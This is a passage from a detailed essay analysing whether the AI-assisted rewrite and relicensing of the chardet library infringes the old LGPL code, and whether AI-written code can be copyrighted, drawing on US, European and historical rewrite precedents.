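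The law does not require a clean room either. Blanchard quotes the programmer antirez, who called it "just an optimization in case of litigation". *NEC v. Intel* (1989) is a better authority. The case concerned microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. An NEC engineer had studied Intel's microcode before writing NEC's, and the judge still found no infringement. NEC had also commissioned a second version from someone who had not seen Intel's. That version resembled Intel's in many of the same places as the first, so the judge concluded that the similarities came from the constraints of the task. Blanchard compares chardet with chardetng to make the same argument.

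Pilgrim would also have to show that the expression was his. He translated Mozilla's detector by hand, and copyright in a derivative work covers only what its author added. His main contribution was the Python wording, and according to git none of it is left. The system of probers and state machines came from Mozilla, so if 7.0.0 had kept that design, whoever now owns Netscape's copyright would have the stronger claim.

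### The Altai test

Courts can find infringement even when two programs have no text in common, so they need a way to compare structure. The best-known method comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), which also involved a rewrite. Claude Arney, a programmer at Altai, had brought source code from his previous employer, Computer Associates, and about 30% of Altai's program OSCAR 3.4 came from that code. When Altai's managers found out, they locked Arney's copy away and had eight programmers who had not worked on version 3.4 rewrite the program from a description of what it had to do. The rewrite took about six months.

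Altai had to pay about $364,000 for version 3.4, but the courts found that the rewritten version 3.5 did not infringe. The trial judge reached that result while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the second team had access to the original code.

The appeals court set out three steps:

1. **Abstraction.** The court describes the original program at several levels, from its overall purpose through its modules and their relationships down to individual lines of code.
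2. **Filtration.** At each level, it removes whatever copyright does not cover. This includes ideas, anything dictated by efficiency, anything required by outside factors such as compatibility or standard programming practice, and anything in the public domain.
3. **Comparison.** It checks whether the defendant copied any of what is left, and how important the copied part is to the original program as a whole.

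Other appeals courts have adopted this method or a similar one. Blanchard applies it in his post and concludes that "there's nothing protectable left to compare". He is nearly right, although some of his reasons are stronger than others.

### Filtering chardet

The old and new libraries share several things at different levels:

| Shared element | Main reason to exclude it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
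| Ruling out encodings and ranking the rest by statistics | An idea or method | Almost none |
| The first three checks, in the same order | Mostly practical necessity | Little |
| Counting zero bytes, import statements, command-line setup | Standard practice | Little |
| Names of functions and parameters, default values | Compatibility with existing programs | Whether copyright covers interfaces |
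| Substitute characters and the encodings used for each language | Facts | Whether the selection is original |
| Encoding eras | Blanchard's own work | Little |
| Table of replacement names for older encodings | Partly facts, partly compatibility | Whether the selection is original |

The first three rows are easy to judge because they describe methods, which copyright does not cover, however clever or laborious they are. The order of the first checks is the closest the two versions come to sharing a structure, but most of that order has a practical explanation.

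Blanchard's argument is weaker for the tables. He calls the encoding eras "factual data", but elsewhere in the same post he describes them as "classification decisions I made". The second description is more accurate, because deciding that an encoding belongs to the modern web and not to older regional systems takes judgment. A court could find a whole set of such decisions original enough to protect. Even then, the LGPL would not bind the new version, because Blanchard made the decisions himself and can license them again.

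The replacement names raise a similar question. Windows-1252 is a sensible name to report for plain ASCII because ASCII text reads the same in both, but UTF-8 would work too, so someone had to choose. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect an expression when there is only one practical way to express the idea. Blanchard makes a similar argument when he says that any programmer would arrive at the same table from the Unicode specification.

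A recent ruling is a reason not to rely too heavily on merger. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that copyright protects headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors attach to court decisions. The court found a "creative spark" in them even though the editors generally follow the wording of the decision and try to stay within 800 characters. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong. Even if it did, the ruling is the law in those states for now, and a table with several reasonable alternatives could also qualify for protection. But chardet's changelog credits the replacement-name option to Blanchard, so the answer is the same as for the encoding eras unless another contributor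 wrote some of the entries.

That leaves the structure of the detection code, which Chan-jo Jun, a German attorney, considered the central issue in a talk at the FOSS Backstage conference in Berlin. According to Blanchard, Jun told the audience to look past the text and check whether the copyrighted "functionality architecture" was the same. Jun also accepted that a program with a genuinely new architecture could carry a new license, whatever tool produced it. The new code uses a sequence of functions to shorten a list of candidates, which is a different architecture from the old code's set of probers that run side by side and each keep their own score. The evidence for this comes mainly from Blanchard, and in a lawsuit an independent expert would have to check it. In *Altai*, the judge appointed a computer scientist from MIT as the expert. But anyone can read both versions, and the critics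 have not identified any part of the old architecture that survived.

That failure matters legally. Richard Fontana made much the same point in a March comment, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Fontana is a lawyer who, according to LWN, worked for Red Hat for much of his career and now works for IBM. He added that nobody had put forward "some viable alternate theory of license violation". He said his comment was not legal advice and described only what he could "currently" see.

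A court might well start by asking Pilgrim to show which parts of chardet are protected expression, which he has not begun to do. In 2023, a US appeals court ruled against the statistics company SAS in its long dispute with World Programming, which had written a compatible product. World Programming had shown that much of the material was unprotected, and SAS had not shown what protected expression was left.

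### Do Blanchard's precedents support him?

Blanchard cites three rulings in support, and each covers less of the dispute than his summary suggests.

The first is *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix wanted to sell a program that played PlayStation games on Apple computers, so its engineers repeatedly copied Sony's BIOS, the console's built-in software, and studied how it worked. The finished product contained none of Sony's code, and the Ninth Circuit held that the copying during development was fair use, an exception to copyright. The main reason was that Sony distributed the BIOS only in machine-readable form, so the engineers had to copy it to access the functions that copyright doesn't protect. Blanchard attributes the result to the absence of Sony's code from the final product, which counted in Connectix's favor but was not the main reason.

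Claude didn't need to copy chardet to find out how it works, because the source is readable, the behavior is documented, and anyone can run it. Blanchard doesn't need to rely on fair use for copying and studying the old files, because the LGPL already allowed him to do both. *Connectix* does help him against the idea that copying during development always makes the result infringing. It can't show that 7.0.0 contains no protected expression, because Sony had conceded that Connectix's product contained none.

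If something protected did survive, he falls back on *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google copied about 11,500 lines of Java declarations, which name functions and specify how to call them, so that Java programmers could easily write Android apps. It wrote its own code to carry out the functions. The Supreme Court assumed that copyright covered the declarations and ruled 6–2 that Google's copying was fair use.

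This decision is good support for keeping chardet's function names, parameters and defaults. Blanchard copied far less than Google did, and for a similar reason, since existing programs depend on them. He also wrote new code behind the interface or had Claude write it. Two points help Pilgrim. The Court stressed that Google used the declarations on a new kind of platform and that Android did not replace Java in its existing markets, whereas chardet 7 replaces chardet 6 for the same users. The Court also never decided whether copyright covers interfaces, and an earlier appeals ruling in the same case that it can has not been clearly overturned. The decision does not extend to the code behind an interface, so it would not excuse copying the detection engine.

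The third case, *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2024), fits better than Blanchard's brief mention suggests. Rimini provides support for Oracle's business software and had written its own files to work with it. The trial judge treated those files as derivative works because they worked only with Oracle's programs. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that compatibility isn't enough and that a derivative work must incorporate protected material from the original. *Rimini* is a strong argument against critics who think a drop-in replacement must be derivative because it accepts the same calls and gives the same kind of answers. The ruling leaves open the possibility that a rewrite incorporates something other than text, so Blanchard still needs the comparison of the two architectures.

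Blanchard also says that courts have upheld clean-room work with far more overlap than his, and gives the clones of IBM's BIOS as an example. IBM does not seem to have sued Compaq over its clone, so no court would have ruled on it. *NEC v. Intel* would have been a better example.

### Could it be a translation?

Case law supports Corbet's example of a Lisp version of chardet. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the defendants had rewritten a dental laboratory management program in a different programming language. The two versions had little or no text in common, but the Third Circuit found infringement because their structures were so similar. It treated everything not necessary to the program's purpose as protected expression. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit found that new levels for the game Duke Nukem 3D infringed because they continued the game's story, although the files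 contained none of its artwork.

Under these cases, a low similarity score is not a defense by itself. But both courts could identify what the defendant had taken, namely the organization of the dental program and the story and characters of the game. A straightforward translation of chardet into Lisp would similarly keep its probers, its state tables and the way they pass results to one another. Version 7.0.0 has none of these. Even under *Whelan*, which the *Altai* judges and many later ones have criticized as too generous to copyright owners, Pilgrim would have to show that the new program is organized like the old one.

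A rewrite that replaced the architecture piece by piece, with the old code guiding every decision, would be a harder case. The Luxembourg experiment came close to that, and a court could reasonably disagree with a low score there. Claude wrote the detection engine before it read *universaldetector.py*, so this argument is hard to apply to the core of 7.0.0.

### What Claude learned in training

Claude had seen chardet in training, so the old code had some influence on the new. American courts have not accepted the reasoning, which some people apply to Claude, that seeing a work in training makes everything a model writes in that area derivative. In 2023, a judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* dismissed a claim that every output of Meta's Llama models was a derivative work of the books used in training. The judge rejected the plaintiffs' argument that they did not need to show any similarity between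 the books and the outputs.

Later rulings have mostly been about the companies that train models, not the people who use them. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use. He assumed for the sake of argument that Claude had memorized parts of the books, but the authors had not claimed that infringing text reached Claude's users. He wrote that the case would be different if it had. Two days later, the judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta, largely because the authors had not proved that Llama harmed the market for their books. The experts in that case could not get Llama to reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the books. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*, the authors asked for permission to appeal and pointed to conflicting rulings in other cases.

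One of them is *ROSS*, which the legal blog *FOSSLaw* describes as the first federal appeals court decision on whether training an AI system on copyrighted material is fair use. ROSS hired a company to write roughly 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and passages from court decisions, and the writers took many of the questions from Thomson Reuters' headnotes. ROSS then used the memos to train a search engine that competed with Thomson Reuters' own. The court held that this was not fair use. Because the search engine only retrieved passages from existing decisions, the ruling did not concern a model that writes new text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in generative AI cases almost immediately.

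If courts extend *ROSS* to models like Claude, Anthropic could be liable for copying chardet and other programs in training. That would not make 7.0.0 a derivative work, because ROSS was liable for how it used the headnotes, whether or not any appeared in its search results.

European courts have disagreed about whether a model that has memorized a work contains a copy of it. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics almost exactly in response to simple prompts, and the court held that both the outputs and the lyrics memorized in the model were infringing copies. A week earlier, in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that an image model was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. Neither ruling was necessarily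 final.

The Munich court's reasoning could apply to the conversation that yannleretaille published, in which Claude wrote out what it presented as a complete file from the old chardet. If the file is accurate, a German court might decide that the model contains a copy of it. That would be a legal problem for Anthropic, but it would affect Blanchard only if the same expression appeared in 7.0.0. Reproducing the code from the model's memory would still count as copying, and Blanchard could be liable even if he did not know about it. The similarity tests make it unlikely that 7.0.0 contains such copying.

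*Doe v. GitHub* probably rules out another claim Pilgrim could make, at least in the Ninth Circuit, about the LGPL notices in the old files. American law forbids removing copyright notices from a work in certain circumstances, and the programmers argued that Copilot did this when it reproduced their code without the notices. Miller held that Copilot had not removed anything, because its output was a new work that had never contained the notices. The case did not address whether Copilot's output infringed the programmers' copyright, so the decision does not protect people who publish copied code from infringement claims.

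### Old code in the context

Claude's reading of *universaldetector.py* affects the case more directly because it limits the defense of independent creation. A person who independently writes the same thing as someone else does not infringe, however close the match. Blanchard could use that defense for the detection engine, with some support from the timing, but not for the replacement names or the other details that Claude extracted from the file. For those he has to rely on the filter or on his own authorship. The reading did not itself infringe copyright, since the LGPL let Blanchard copy the file and give it to a model.

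Blanchard says that he owns the copyright in the code of the three files he deliberately gave to Claude and can license it as he likes. He is right about the code he wrote from scratch, but *universaldetector.py* descends from Pilgrim's port, and being the last person to edit a line does not transfer copyright in what was there before. If Claude had carried over the way that file started its probers and chose among their results, Blanchard's 510 lines would not have been a defense. But most of what Claude carried over was interface details and a table that Blanchard seems to have added himself.

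The old test files are a separate problem. Debian's packagers write that the project collected them from "random places" and that most have no detailed copyright information. Chardet's users had complained about this in at least two issues, and Debian removed some files clearly incompatible with its guidelines. Judging by its name, one file came from Pilgrim's website, diveintomark.org. The LGPL was probably never the right license for many of the files, because the people who ran chardet could not license other people's web pages.

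Publishing these files may infringe the rights of whoever wrote them, whether chardet is under the LGPL or the MIT license. It does not affect the detector's license, because running a program on a web page does not make the page part of the program. Blanchard's statistical models are a little closer to the texts they were built from, but a table of how often each pair of bytes occurs doesn't reproduce anyone's sentences. Test code could be protected, unlike the behavior it checks, so it would matter if Claude had copied old test scripts, but Blanchard's log contains no sign that it did.

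### European law

The European Union's Software Directive protects the expression of a program but not the ideas and principles behind it, including those behind its interfaces. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule in 2012 in a dispute between SAS and World Programming, whose product could run scripts that customers had written for SAS's software and produce the same results. The court held that a program's functionality, programming language and data file format are not forms of expression that the directive protects. Otherwise, it reasoned, a company could monopolize ideas.

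On that basis, Blanchard was free in Europe to write a library that gives the same answers as chardet. The directive also lets a lawful user observe, study and test a program to work out its principles, so he could run the old versions and record what they did.

World Programming had never seen SAS's source code, though, and the court stressed this. It warned that someone who obtained the source code for a language or data format and used it to create similar elements in another program might be reproducing part of the original. Claude's work on the replacement names looks uncomfortably similar, because Claude read the table in the source and then put the same entries into the new library. The directive also gives the owner control over translations and adaptations of a program, so Jun's question about the architecture would matter in a European court too.

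These rules probably lead to the same result as in the United States, because the shared material is small and mostly Blanchard's. But a European judge might be less willing to overlook what Claude read, and would not have to follow an American ruling. People download chardet all over the world, and each country applies its own copyright law.

### How much legal risk remains?

Bruce Perens, who wrote the original version of the Open Source Definition but is not a lawyer, gave practical advice in a GitHub comment that Blanchard quotes. He did not recommend rejecting an AI-assisted open-source program "on the basis of legal risk at this time", as long as someone had verified its low similarity to other works. He reasoned that AI, like a blender, mixes so much human knowledge that nobody can recognize the result as derived from any one source.

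The advice is sensible for chardet, but the reason given for it is too broad. Models sometimes reproduce recognizable passages from their training data, and the comparison doesn't fit a model that has just read a particular file. Low similarity also rules out less than Perens implies, as the Luxembourg experiment showed. In chardet's case, the logs and the different architecture provide the evidence that a similarity score can't.

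Meeker thinks Fontana's analysis is "probably" right about copyright. Meeker may be more sympathetic than most to this kind of reuse, having filed a brief in support of ROSS, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*. But Meeker advises caution about rewriting software just to escape copyleft. People may not trust the result enough to use it. It is also in effect a fork, a separate version that somebody has to maintain, which almost always costs more than complying with the license. Blanchard avoided much of that cost because he already maintained chardet and had other reasons to rewrite it.

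Meeker's other concern is how long copyright lasts. The copyright in code from 2006 will outlive its author by decades and pass to heirs, who may know nothing about open source or dislike it. Pilgrim's silence since March does not remove the risk of a lawsuit. In the United States, a copyright owner has three years to sue over an infringement, but each new infringing release can start another three-year period. If 7.0.0 contains protected expression, every later version that keeps it could give Pilgrim, or eventually his heirs, a new claim.

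## Can AI-written code be copyrighted and licensed?

Even if version 7.0.0 doesn't infringe anyone's copyright, Blanchard may not own it. American copyright law protects only what people create, and Claude wrote the code, so in the United States he probably owns a few parts of the new library and nobody owns the rest. This matters little to chardet's users, because he has given away nearly every right an owner would have, but it would matter much more if he had kept a copyleft license.

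### Infringement and ownership

Much of the argument in March confused whether the new code infringes the copyright in the old code with whether anyone holds a copyright in the new code. The answers can differ. Someone who photocopies a novel can infringe the novelist's copyright, but owns no copyright in the copy because they created nothing new. A computer-generated table of random numbers probably has no copyright owner either, but it probably doesn't infringe anyone's copyright.

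Blanchard could have infringed Pilgrim's copyright even if nobody owns Claude's code, and he wouldn't own that code merely because he copied nothing. In a social media thread that bkuhn also joined, a user called scy doubted that "not copyrightable" also meant "not a license violation". Another user, Foxboron, replied that a license violation usually implies a copyright violation. That is true, but the relevant copyright is the one in the old code.

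*Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* describes the maintainers' position as a "legal paradox" with three parts: a "copyright vacuum", a "derivative trap" and an "ownership void". The vacuum and the void are the same possibility, that nobody owns the code. The maintainers would then have no standing to license it, which is the post's concern, but nobody would need a license from them either.

### The human authorship rule

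The leading American case concerns an image produced by an AI system called the Creativity Machine. Stephen Thaler, the computer scientist who built the system, applied in 2019 to register the copyright in the image, naming the machine as the author and himself as the owner. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in March 2025.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, Judge Millett (2025) held that the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Act doesn't define "author", but it bases the length of most copyrights on the author's lifetime, lets a surviving spouse and children inherit certain rights, and requires a signature to transfer ownership. Millett did not treat any one of these provisions as a test of authorship, since many human authors have no children, but reasoned that together they show Congress meant authors to be human.

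The court did not decide how much a person has to contribute. Thaler had told the Copyright Office that the machine made the picture autonomously. He later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised the point too late. Millett added that people can hold copyright in work they make with AI if the author is the person, not the machine.

On 2 March 2026, the date chardet's changelog gives for version 7.0.0, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* overstated this decision when it concluded that the Court had "effectively solidified" the human authorship requirement. Declining a case leaves the lower court's ruling in place but doesn't endorse it, and Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines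 to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (2026) notes that the justices could still take up the issue in another case. Thaler's appeal also concerned works with no direct human contribution, whereas Blanchard contributed a great deal.

### Prompts, selection and editing

The most detailed American guidance on works that combine human and AI contributions is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). It concludes that prompts alone do not make someone the author of the result with the technology then available, because a prompt conveys ideas, which copyright doesn't cover, and the AI system determines how they are expressed.

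To illustrate this, the Office used Google's Gemini to generate a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt was long but didn't specify the cat's breed, pose or expression, so Gemini filled them in. It also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper.

In the Copyright Office's view, revising a prompt many times doesn't make the output copyrightable. It compares this to rolling dice again, because the user gets more pictures to choose from but no more control over what is in them. The effort doesn't count either, since American copyright depends on originality.

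Jason Allen is challenging this view in federal court in Colorado. He used more than 600 prompts to make a prize-winning image with the AI system Midjourney, and the Office refused to register it. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* reports that Allen compares AI to a camera, relying on an 1884 Supreme Court decision that photographers can be authors. The case was still undecided in July 2026, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described Allen's request for a ruling.

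The Office recognizes copyright in what a person adds to AI output, but not in the rest. An artist who gives the system a drawing keeps the copyright in whatever parts of it remain visible in the result. Someone who edits the output creatively owns the copyright in the edits. A creative selection and arrangement of many pieces can also be copyrighted.

Courts don't have to follow the Copyright Office, and its report predates most of the progress in coding agents. The Office said it might have to revise its conclusion if users gained more control over the result. But it also said more automation could strengthen that conclusion, and coding agents have improved largely by doing more of the work unsupervised.

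### Did Blanchard do enough?

Blanchard told Pilgrim that he was "deeply involved in designing, reviewing, and iterating on every aspect" of the new version. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning, most of that work does not make him the code's author.

His thirteen requirements are nearly all ideas about what the library should do. Courts were rejecting authorship claims based on such ideas long before AI could write code. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), which the Office cites, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a company that had commissioned a program, writing that someone who supplies the idea for a program is no more its author than someone who supplies the disk. The design document and the plan are more detailed, and Blanchard may own whatever text he wrote in them, but owning that text is different from owning the program it describes.

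Blanchard's reviews are harder to assess. Telling Claude to correct a fault was another prompt, but if he rewrote a function himself, he owns any original expression he put into it. The published transcripts would help an expert separate the two, though Blanchard says he revised the code through Claude, so there may be little handwritten code.

Blanchard has a better claim to some of the material he brought over from version 6.0.0. The encoding eras were his own decisions and are still recognizable in the new library, much like a person's drawing that remains visible in an AI-generated image. Even this claim needs checking, because he writes in his later post that he had used Claude for most of his coding for about six months, which probably includes some of the work on 6.0.0.

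Blanchard could also claim copyright in the arrangement of the twelve detection stages. But his defense against Pilgrim is that the task itself leads programmers to such choices. If a court accepts this defense and excludes methods and practical necessities from the old library's copyright, it has to exclude them from the new library's as well, which would leave Blanchard owning less of his own code.

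### Other countries

Most countries that have considered the question also require a human author, but some seem to require less human contribution. The U.S. Copyright Office surveyed several of these countries' positions as of January 2025. Under South Korea's guidance, which is close to the American position, copyright covers only the parts that a person has changed or creatively arranged. Japan's guidelines also include as factors how detailed the prompts were, how many attempts the user made and how the user chose among the results.

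In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court went further, holding that a man owned the copyright in an image he had made with the AI system Stable Diffusion because his choice of more than 150 prompts and his later adjustments reflected his own intellectual work. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, but if they followed it, Blanchard's five days of instructing and correcting Claude might well make him the author of chardet 7.0.0 in China.

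British law has a separate rule, from 1988, for works that a computer generates without a human author. The copyright lasts 50 years and belongs to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work, which for chardet 7.0 would most likely be Blanchard. The same code could therefore have a copyright owner in the UK but not in the US.

### What each answer means for users

The table shows what people who redistribute chardet 7 would have to do in each case.

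| Status of the new code | Under the MIT license | Under 0BSD |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative of the old code | Follow the LGPL | Follow the LGPL |
| Independent, and Blanchard owns it | Keep the copyright notice and license text | Nothing |
| Independent, and nobody owns it | Nothing | Nothing |

If the code is derivative, Blanchard's choice of license can't remove the LGPL's conditions, whether or not he owns the new parts. Companies that had put chardet 7 into closed products without meeting those conditions would be infringing, even if they had relied on the MIT license in good faith, and could face claims for the copies they had already distributed. In future they could treat chardet 7 as an LGPL library, like version 5 or 6. People who only run the library on their own computers would face little risk, since the LGPL doesn't restrict that.

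If Blanchard owns the code, the MIT license works as usual, and he could sue someone who removed the notice. If nobody owns it, he can't enforce that condition, and anyone can use the code in any way. In the comments on Corbet's article, dskoll suggested that someone could then add LGPL code and effectively turn the whole library back into an LGPL project. That would work only for the new combined version, and anyone could still use the original code without conditions.

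Under American law, Blanchard most likely owns the copyright to a few parts of the code, scattered among others that nobody owns. Users could not easily tell which lines he owns, and ownership might differ in other countries.

### From MIT to 0BSD

Blanchard dealt with this uncertainty by dropping the one license condition it affected, the requirement to keep a notice. Version 7.3.0, released on 24 March 2026, replaced the MIT license with 0BSD, which has no such requirement. Anavi (2026), who was updating chardet for a project that builds Linux systems for embedded devices, dates the source code change to 22 March.

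chardet's changelog says that people should consider all the earlier 7.x releases 0BSD-licensed as well. Blanchard also edited the entry for 7.0.0, which now describes a "0BSD-licensed rewrite" where the chardet changelog originally had "MIT-licensed". Anyone who reads only the current entry for that version could wrongly conclude that the library went straight from the LGPL to 0BSD.

Blanchard says that 0BSD "sidesteps the question of whether AI-generated code is copyrightable". For practical purposes it does, because 0BSD gives everyone unconditional permission to use any code whose copyright he owns, and nobody needs permission to use the rest. A license also seems safer than declaring the code to be in the public domain, because he may own more of it in some countries than in the United States.

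Alex Rembish contributed the UTF-7 bug fix in version 7.0.1 while the project was under the MIT license. If the fix contains any protected expression, Blanchard needed Rembish's agreement to drop the MIT license's notice requirement when he applied 0BSD to the earlier releases. A short bug fix may contain none, so the risk is tiny, but the same rule had prevented Blanchard from relicensing the old library.

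### Why copyleft needs an owner

A commenter called vadim wrote under Corbet's article that the MIT license is "already very close to no copyright at all", so a maintainer who chose it would hardly care if much of the code turned out to be in the public domain. The commenter added that copyright matters far more for licenses like the GPL.

Copyleft depends on the threat of an infringement claim. If nobody holds the copyright in a GPL program, a company can ignore the license and sell a modified version while keeping its changes secret. The license might still bind people who had agreed to it as a contract, but not someone who got a copy elsewhere and never agreed to it.

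Restoring the LGPL to version 7.0.0, as Pilgrim asked, would have been fully effective only if he was right about infringement or if Blanchard owned much more of the new code than American law probably gives him. If the code is derivative, the LGPL would have bound users because of the old expression in it. If the code is independent and has no owner, there would have been no copyright for the license to rely on, and a company could have put the library in a closed product anyway.

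Ronacher suggests that a court could put all AI-generated code in the public domain because people had contributed too little to it. Such a ruling would go well beyond *Thaler*, and the Copyright Office prefers to judge each work separately. The legal scholar Asay argues more narrowly in *Artificial Code* that much AI-generated software has no copyright under current American law, which is enough to weaken licenses that depend on copyright.

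Copyleft projects that people wrote mostly by hand are in a stronger position. Anyone who copies the whole program also copies the human-written parts, so the license still applies. But someone could copy only a module that an AI wrote and use it freely. To stop them, the project would have to show that a person had written enough of that module for copyright to apply. Git records wouldn't be enough proof, since they list Blanchard as the author of all of chardet 7.0.0.

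American owners generally have to register a work before they can sue over it, and the U.S. Copyright Office asks applicants to disclose any AI-generated material beyond a trivial amount. Credits such as "Dan Blanchard via Claude", which chardet now uses in its changelog, would make that disclosure easier. In a copyleft project, a defendant could use the same credits to argue that the parts credited this way have no owner.

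## Was GNU's reimplementation of UNIX the same thing?

In March 2026, Salvatore Sanfilippo, the creator of the Redis database, argued in *GNU and the AI reimplementations* that the chardet rewrite belongs to a respectable tradition. He wrote that the GNU project had reimplemented UNIX by a similar process, and that many of the people now protesting had cheered it on. He is right that the same copyright rules apply to both. But GNU told its programmers to stay away from the original code, and Blanchard and Claude did not stay away from chardet's. GNU also replaced proprietary software with copyleft software, while chardet moved away from copyleft.

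AT&T's Bell Labs created the UNIX operating system around 1970, and people needed a license from AT&T to use its source code. Richard Stallman started GNU in 1983 to write a free replacement for all of UNIX, from the kernel (the core program that controls the hardware) to the everyday commands that copy, sort and search files.

### Antirez's argument

The essay's main argument has four steps:

1. GNU's programmers rewrote the UNIX tools by studying how they behaved. Linus Torvalds later wrote the Linux kernel after studying Minix, a small UNIX-like system.
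2. This was lawful because copyright protects a program's expression but not its ideas or behavior.
3. AI makes the same process much faster and cheaper, but the process is still lawful.
4. People who accepted these rules when they liked the result must also accept them when they don't.

Antirez describes two ways to reimplement a program with a coding agent. One is to have the agent turn the program into a specification, then write new code from it in a separate session. The other is to give the agent the source code and tell it to write something as different as possible. He thinks the second method can work well because a strong model can use the original to avoid copying it. He also suggests having an agent check the result and replace anything too similar. That check seems necessary, since identical runs in the Luxembourg experiment produced very different similarity scores. However,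 the experiment's prompts asked only for a new architecture, not for code that differed from the original as much as possible.

He thinks a good rewrite should add something, such as speed or lower memory use, and he calls this "the Stallman way". He thinks a rewrite that adds nothing may be lazy but is still fair.

### What GNU told its programmers

GNU's rule about source code was stricter than antirez suggests. He writes that Stallman asked programmers to avoid looking at the original implementation. The GNU Project's *GNU coding standards* (February 1989), a guide for contributors, opens with "Don't in any circumstances refer to Unix source code" and applies the same rule to all other proprietary programs. GNU's own kernel was still unfinished then. The 2021 edition has the same rule.

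Antirez guesses that many GNU programmers had seen UNIX code anyway. GNU let someone with "a vague recollection of the internals" of a UNIX program write a replacement, but asked them to organize it differently so that the remembered details would no longer matter. For example, UNIX tools generally tried to save memory, so a GNU programmer could aim for speed and read a whole file into memory at once. GNU's assembler used one pass instead of the UNIX version's two.

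This advice may be the basis for antirez's claim that Stallman wanted every tool to be recognizably different from the original. In the guide, though, the advice is for people who remembered UNIX code, and it concerns internal differences. The GNU project wanted its tools to behave compatibly with Berkeley's version of UNIX, but it welcomed extra features.

chardet 7.0 has a different architecture from the old library, so it follows the advice about design well. But Blanchard's memory of the old code was anything but vague, and Claude read parts of it during the work, some of them because he told it to. A GNU contributor who did the same with UNIX code would have broken the project's first rule.

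Another passage in the 2021 edition supports Blanchard's position more. GNU requires contributors to sign legal papers before it uses their code, but a maintainer who receives an implementation and writes a different one of the same idea doesn't need papers from the sender. The GNU Project therefore accepts that a person can read code and then write an independent program for the same purpose. The situation is less adversarial than chardet's because the sender wanted to help, but the policy is hard to reconcile with Pilgrim's view that exposure alone settles the matter.

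### What Torvalds knew of Minix

The history of Linux supports antirez better. Andrew Tanenbaum, a computer scientist, taught operating systems from a book about UNIX's internals until AT&T prohibited such teaching. He then wrote Minix for his students and published its full source code in a 1987 textbook. In *Some Notes on the "Who wrote Linux" Kerfuffle, Release 1.5* (Tanenbaum, 2004), he says that Minix contained no AT&T code, although he had taught from the UNIX book and spent several summers with the UNIX group at Bell Labs.

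Torvalds owned Tanenbaum's textbook and used Minix while developing Linux. Minix was not fully free at the time, since companies that wanted to sell it had to pay the publisher a royalty. According to Tanenbaum, Minix influenced Linux in many ways, including the layout of the file system and the names in the source tree. He still concluded that "the code was his", meaning Torvalds's.

Antirez infers that Tanenbaum considered such rewrites fair because he criticized Linux's design in 1992 without complaining about copyright. The posts in O'Reilly's *The Tanenbaum-Torvalds Debate* (1999) are mostly about design. Tanenbaum called Linux "a giant step back into the 1970s" because it put everything in one large kernel, whereas Minix's microkernel left jobs such as managing files to separate programs. He gave more direct evidence of his view in 2004, when he wrote that the people who had reimplemented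 UNIX had acted legally and stolen nothing.

Tanenbaum's main evidence that Torvalds hadn't copied Minix was that Linux had a fundamentally different design, which Tanenbaum considered worse. Blanchard's strongest evidence about chardet is of the same kind. The cases differ in that Torvalds had never maintained Minix, and Linux was never a new version of it.

### Compaq and Berkeley

Two other rewrites from that period show how much trouble people took to keep the original code out of the new version.

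The first is Compaq's clone of IBM's BIOS, which Willison compared with the chardet rewrite. IBM had published the BIOS code in a manual. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion says Compaq's lawyers warned that anyone who had even glanced at the code could taint the project. Compaq therefore used a clean room, with one programmer on each side. Canion says some companies that copied from the manual "ended up getting sued and shut down".

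Canion mentions two programmers, but PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts* puts the effort at 15 senior programmers, several months and $1 million. Canion may have been describing the two roles, or leaving out the testers. Either way, Compaq thought the separation was worth a lot of money. Antirez calls clean rooms an optimization for litigation, and Compaq's clean room fits that description, but it was a far more thorough precaution than Blanchard's.

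The second rewrite took place at the University of California, Berkeley, which distributed its own version of UNIX, called BSD, that contained AT&T code. Marshall Kirk McKusick, one of BSD's developers, describes the work in a history published by O'Reilly. His colleague Keith Bostic asked volunteers to rewrite the UNIX utilities using only their published descriptions. Their only reward was to be named in the list of contributors, yet within 18 months they had rewritten nearly all the important utilities and libraries. Bostic, McKusick and Mike Karels then went through the whole distribution file by file, removing AT&T's code, until only six kernel files remained that they couldn't easily replace. They left those out and released the rest in June 1991 under a permissive license.

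BSD is in some ways a closer precedent for chardet than GNU is. Its developers had worked with the original code for years, and the new code replaced the old within an existing project. An AT&T subsidiary sued a company that sold a completed version of the system, and later sued Berkeley. The judge refused to stop distribution and dismissed most of the claims. Under a January 1994 settlement, Berkeley removed three of about 18,000 files, made small changes to others and added the subsidiary's copyright notices to about 70.

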